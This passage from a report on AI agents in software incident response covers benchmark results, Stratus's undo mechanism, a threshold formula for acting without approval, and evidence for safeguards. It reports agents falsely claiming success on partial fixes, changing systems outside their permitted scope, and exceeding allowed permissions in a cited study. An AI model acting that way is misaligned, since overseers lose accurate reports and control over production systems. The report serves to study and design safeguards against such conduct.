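An alert can also clear because things have got worse. If an agent blocked all traffic to a failing service, the service's error alert would clear, just as the inventory service raised no errors once it stopped receiving requests. A cleared alert is therefore reasonable evidence of mitigation if the alert measures whether customers' requests succeed and customers are still sending them, but it is poor evidence that the cause is gone.

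Fu and colleagues designed Incident-Arena around this problem. It has 20 tasks on three applications: shop software, business software and a messaging system. After the agent finishes, a program sends traffic for three minutes and checks speed and errors. It then restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and looks for lost data and changes outside the agent's permitted scope. Ten combinations of agent and model made 3,000 attempts at different levels of reasoning effort. The 64.3% comes from the best combination at its best setting.

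The agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, and in 55% of runs they eventually took every action in the reference solution. But only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent stopped while the service was still recovering or left damage such as duplicate records. In nearly all the rest, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting it had already fixed.

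Partial fixes were especially likely to go unnoticed. On the 12 tasks with several faults, agents applied only part of the solution in 595 runs. They reported success in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. The SREGym agents similarly tended to stop after finding one contributing cause.

Other failures look more like the result of a wrong diagnosis. In 448 of the 1,948 failed runs, the agent changed something the task didn't permit. Where the records allow a comparison, 59% of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. In 782 failed runs, some of them among the 448, the change held when the agent reported success but failed after a restart or when the trigger recurred. In some of these runs, the agent may have understood the fault but not made its change permanent.

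Extra reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five effort settings, the average pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost per run more than doubled.

Gao and colleagues found the same gap between getting a service working and keeping it working. Their agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system functioned, 80.9% on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% on whether the agent had cleaned up afterwards. The decline is only suggestive, because the three kinds of check come from different tasks and the cleanup checks come from just two. GPT-5.2 also did far worse in Protogeros and colleagues' network tests when the task included making a repair without breaking anything else. Agents thus appear better at repair than at diagnosis mainly in tests that check the repair loosely.

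In DBA-Bench, a test on live databases cited by Fu and colleagues, human administrators safely repaired the database in 93.4% of scenarios, while the best automated system did so in 17.9%.

### How Stratus undoes its mistakes

Chen, Pan and colleagues built Stratus so that it can try a fix, see that it made things worse, and go back. It separates the agents that investigate, which can only read, from the agents that change the system. Each attempted fix goes through these steps:

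1. Stratus saves the current state and computes a severity score, a weighted sum of the active alerts, the broken service guarantees and the unhealthy machines.
2. One agent runs a plan of at most 20 commands. No other agent can change the system in the meantime.
3. Stratus computes the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest.

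In one of the researchers' examples, a plan installs a faulty version of a program, and the severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30. Stratus reverses the plan, which brings the severity back to 15. In another, moving work off a machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before lowering it to 9, and Stratus keeps the change. Stratus blocks commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup instead of deleting it.

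Stratus solved two of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab with one attempt per problem. When it could retry but not undo its changes, it solved three, because each new attempt started with the changes the last one had left behind. When it could do both, it solved nine. The test is small and the model is old, but the jump from three to nine is large, and a newer model would still sometimes need to back out of a bad plan. The retries took time, and the full version averaged about 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with just over one minute for a single attempt.

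The guarantee covers only the state before and after each plan, so customers would still experience the rise from 12 to 18 during the plan. The severity score also can't detect a hidden fault or lost evidence, so a restart that merely clears an alert passes. Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo is difficult when a system interacts with the outside world. At Knight, a system like Stratus might have detected that removing the code made matters worse and put it back, but it couldn't have reversed the trades.

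### When should an agent act without approval?

Suppose that a right action saves B minutes compared with waiting for an engineer, and that a wrong one costs C extra minutes. If the action is right with probability p, acting at once saves p × B − (1 − p) × C minutes on average. That is positive only when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

If a right action saves 30 minutes (B = 30) and a wrong one loses 90 (C = 90), the agent should act only if its chance of being right exceeds 75%. At 75% it breaks even on average, because three right actions save 90 minutes and one wrong action loses 90.

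The threshold depends heavily on how easily someone can reverse the action. The times in this table are invented.

| Action | Saved if right | Lost if wrong | Chance of being right must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a release that engineers can quickly reinstall | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 25% |
| Change a setting on every server | 30 minutes | 90 minutes | 75% |
| Wipe a database that takes a day to restore | 30 minutes | 1,440 minutes | 98% |

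The first hypothesis of Meta's agent is right about 40% of the time. An agent whose fixes were right 40% of the time would save an average of six minutes per incident on the first kind of action and lose an average of 42 minutes on the second.

The probability in the formula is the chance that the action works, which the chance of a correct diagnosis only roughly approximates. In SREGym, Codex diagnosed 70.0% of the problems correctly but fixed 63.7%, while Stratus on Sonnet 4.6 fixed more problems than it diagnosed correctly. A company using the formula should therefore measure how often its agent's past fixes worked for each kind of action.

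B also shrinks when an engineer is available. If someone can check the proposed fix within five minutes, acting without approval saves only those five minutes, and with C = 90 the threshold rises to 95%. Skipping approval makes the most sense at night, or when each minute of the outage does a lot of damage.

This calculation is unreliable when the agent's confidence is poorly calibrated. Tool A in the previous section's example gave 90% confidence to answers that were right 60% of the time. In the case where a correct fix saves 30 minutes and a wrong one wastes 90, that confidence would predict an average saving of 18 minutes per incident (0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 90), but the agent would actually lose 18 (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 90). With the easily reversed action, where a mistake wastes only ten minutes, it would still save 14. Reversible actions are therefore a good place to start with an agent whose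 confidence nobody has checked.

C also has to include rare disasters. If 1% of wrong actions lose a week instead of 90 minutes, the average time lost to a wrong action roughly doubles, from 90 minutes to 190, and the threshold rises from 75% to 86%. A few dozen past incidents are unlikely to include an event that rare, so a team that estimates C from its own records will probably set the threshold too low.

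### The evidence for each safeguard

Giving an agent read-only access requires the least evidence that its diagnoses are reliable, because an agent that can't change a system can't carry out a wrong fix. A person may still carry it out, and the SQLite case shows that even reading can do damage, so an agent should work on copies of fragile data. Permissions have to enforce the limits on what an agent can do. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents given vague instructions for operations work exceeded what they were allowed to do in 55.8–67.8% of runs.

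Amazon and the SEC have both backed approval by a second person. The engineers involved in Amazon's December incident hadn't needed a second person's approval, according to the Financial Times text in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of Knight's installation could have revealed the missed server.

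These judgments were made after the event, though, and the experimental evidence is less encouraging. In the study of difficult questions described earlier, people adopted 77% of a model's right suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. If engineers did the same with an agent that is right 40% of the time, 46% of the fixes they approved would be right, which is barely an improvement on 40%. Engineers may well do better because they can query the system before they decide, but only if they take the time to query it.

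Some products leave people very little time to review a fix. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports on a NeuBird agent that acts as incident commander. NeuBird's president said the agent can help roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds", subject to customers' approvals. No person can review a change that quickly, so these approvals must largely be rules that customers set in advance. The interview appeared on a site whose parent company is a paid media partner of the event where NeuBird launched the product.

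Automatic checks before each action help somewhat. *RAIL Guard* (2026) reports that checking an agent's planned actions and having it revise unsafe ones cut the rate of unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.1%, with 1,600 runs per condition and no measurable loss in completed tasks. In system administration, the category closest to incident response, the rate fell from about 21.5% but was still 16.5%.

Staged and reversible changes have the best experimental support. On 13 problems, Stratus did three times as well with undo as without it. Staging means applying a fix to one server and comparing it with the others before going further. If Knight's staff had removed the new code from one server first, that server would have started to misbehave, but six working ones would have remained. Staging helps only if someone checks the result, though. Knight had also installed the new code in stages over several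 days, and nobody noticed that one server had been skipped.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes first trying each fix in a copy of the system. A program then estimates how far damage from the fix could spread, and the fix reaches production only if there is enough confidence that it can be reversed. The copy is most useful if it reproduces the fault, which is hard when the failure depends on real traffic.

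Checking a fix afterwards takes little effort. The failures in Incident-Arena show that agents should check whether the service stays healthy under real traffic, whether the fix survives a restart, and whether any damage remains. Once the checks pass, the agent should leave the system alone. Runs in which the agent reported success within two minutes of its last correct action passed 71.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% when it waited ten minutes or more. The slower runs often failed because the agent kept working and broke something it had fixed. Harder tasks may explain part of the gap, but quicker runs also did better within individual tasks, by 20 points on average.

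*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's own mistakes. The system checks the environment for signs that the agent has caused an incident, guides the agent through containing the damage, and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Each step succeeded more than 90% of the time with three types of agent. All of these checks rely on accurate data, so anyone who can tamper with a system's telemetry can mislead an agent that acts on it.
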